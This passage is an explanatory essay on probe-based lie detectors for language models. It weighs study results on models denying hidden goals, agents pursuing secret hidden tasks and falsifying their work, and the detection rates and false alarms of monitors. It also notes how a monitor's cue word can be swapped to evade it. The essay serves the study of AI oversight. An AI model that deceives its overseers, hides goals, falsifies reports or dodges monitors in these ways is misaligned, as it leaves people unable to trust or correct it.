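In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with larger models, more training data and more complex probes. In much of their dataset of 163,016 conversations, the assistant first gives an honest or deceptive answer, then answers a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" honestly or deceptively, with all four combinations included. A "Yes" can therefore be true or false, and an earlier lie can be followed by either an honest or a deceptive answer.

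They then tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. The transcripts had the same structure and didn't include the written reasoning, but a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

A general difference between the two models could produce this result, but it would not explain another test, in which the probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Familiarity remains a possible confound, because a model may process text about a goal differently after training on it. As a negative control, researchers could train a model on the same number of texts about a fictional AI's goal, then have the model truthfully deny having that goal.

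### When a correlate is enough

One reply to these criticisms is that a monitor can be useful without isolating its concept, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it detects smoke rather than fire. Smith and colleagues criticize existing deception tests but write that a detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risks in several ways.

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately train their probes to detect a correlate of deceptive intent, namely statements that a model believes to be false. They then use the probes to monitor software agents, some of which have secret instructions to carry out a hidden task. After each step, they insert a question about whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, and an answer denying it. In one set of tests, the best probe identified steps towards the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that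 read only the agent's actions. The negatives included steps that the same agents took before they began the hidden task, so detecting the secret instructions alone would not have been enough.

The argument holds only if the correlate persists in deployment. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that worked almost perfectly on lies that models were instructed to tell. At the threshold for actual use, it caught only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The lies it missed were subtle, according to the paper, so the lack of an instruction to lie may not be the only reason it missed them.

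An overall detection rate can hide such a failure. In the smaller model's test set, 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses were spontaneous. A monitor that caught every instructed lie and 9% of the spontaneous ones would catch 92% of the lies in this set, but only 9% in a deployment where every lie was spontaneous.

People can also remove a correlate on purpose. For example, someone who discovers that a monitor reacts to the word "kill" can use another word. A correlate is harder to remove if the model needs it to carry out the harmful behaviour than if it comes from the wording of the training examples.

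The correlate must also be rare enough in harmless use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs with falsification, but with a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If a harmless run has 20 turns and false alarms are independent, a 2% rate per turn flags a third of harmless runs, and a 1% rate still flags 18%.

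A score based on a reliable correlate works for some uses but not others. If a test-awareness probe tracks benchmark format, a company could still use it to sort its own logs, as long as its tests keep that format. But the probe could not show that a larger model is more aware of being tested, because a higher score might only mean that the larger model represents multiple-choice questions more clearly.
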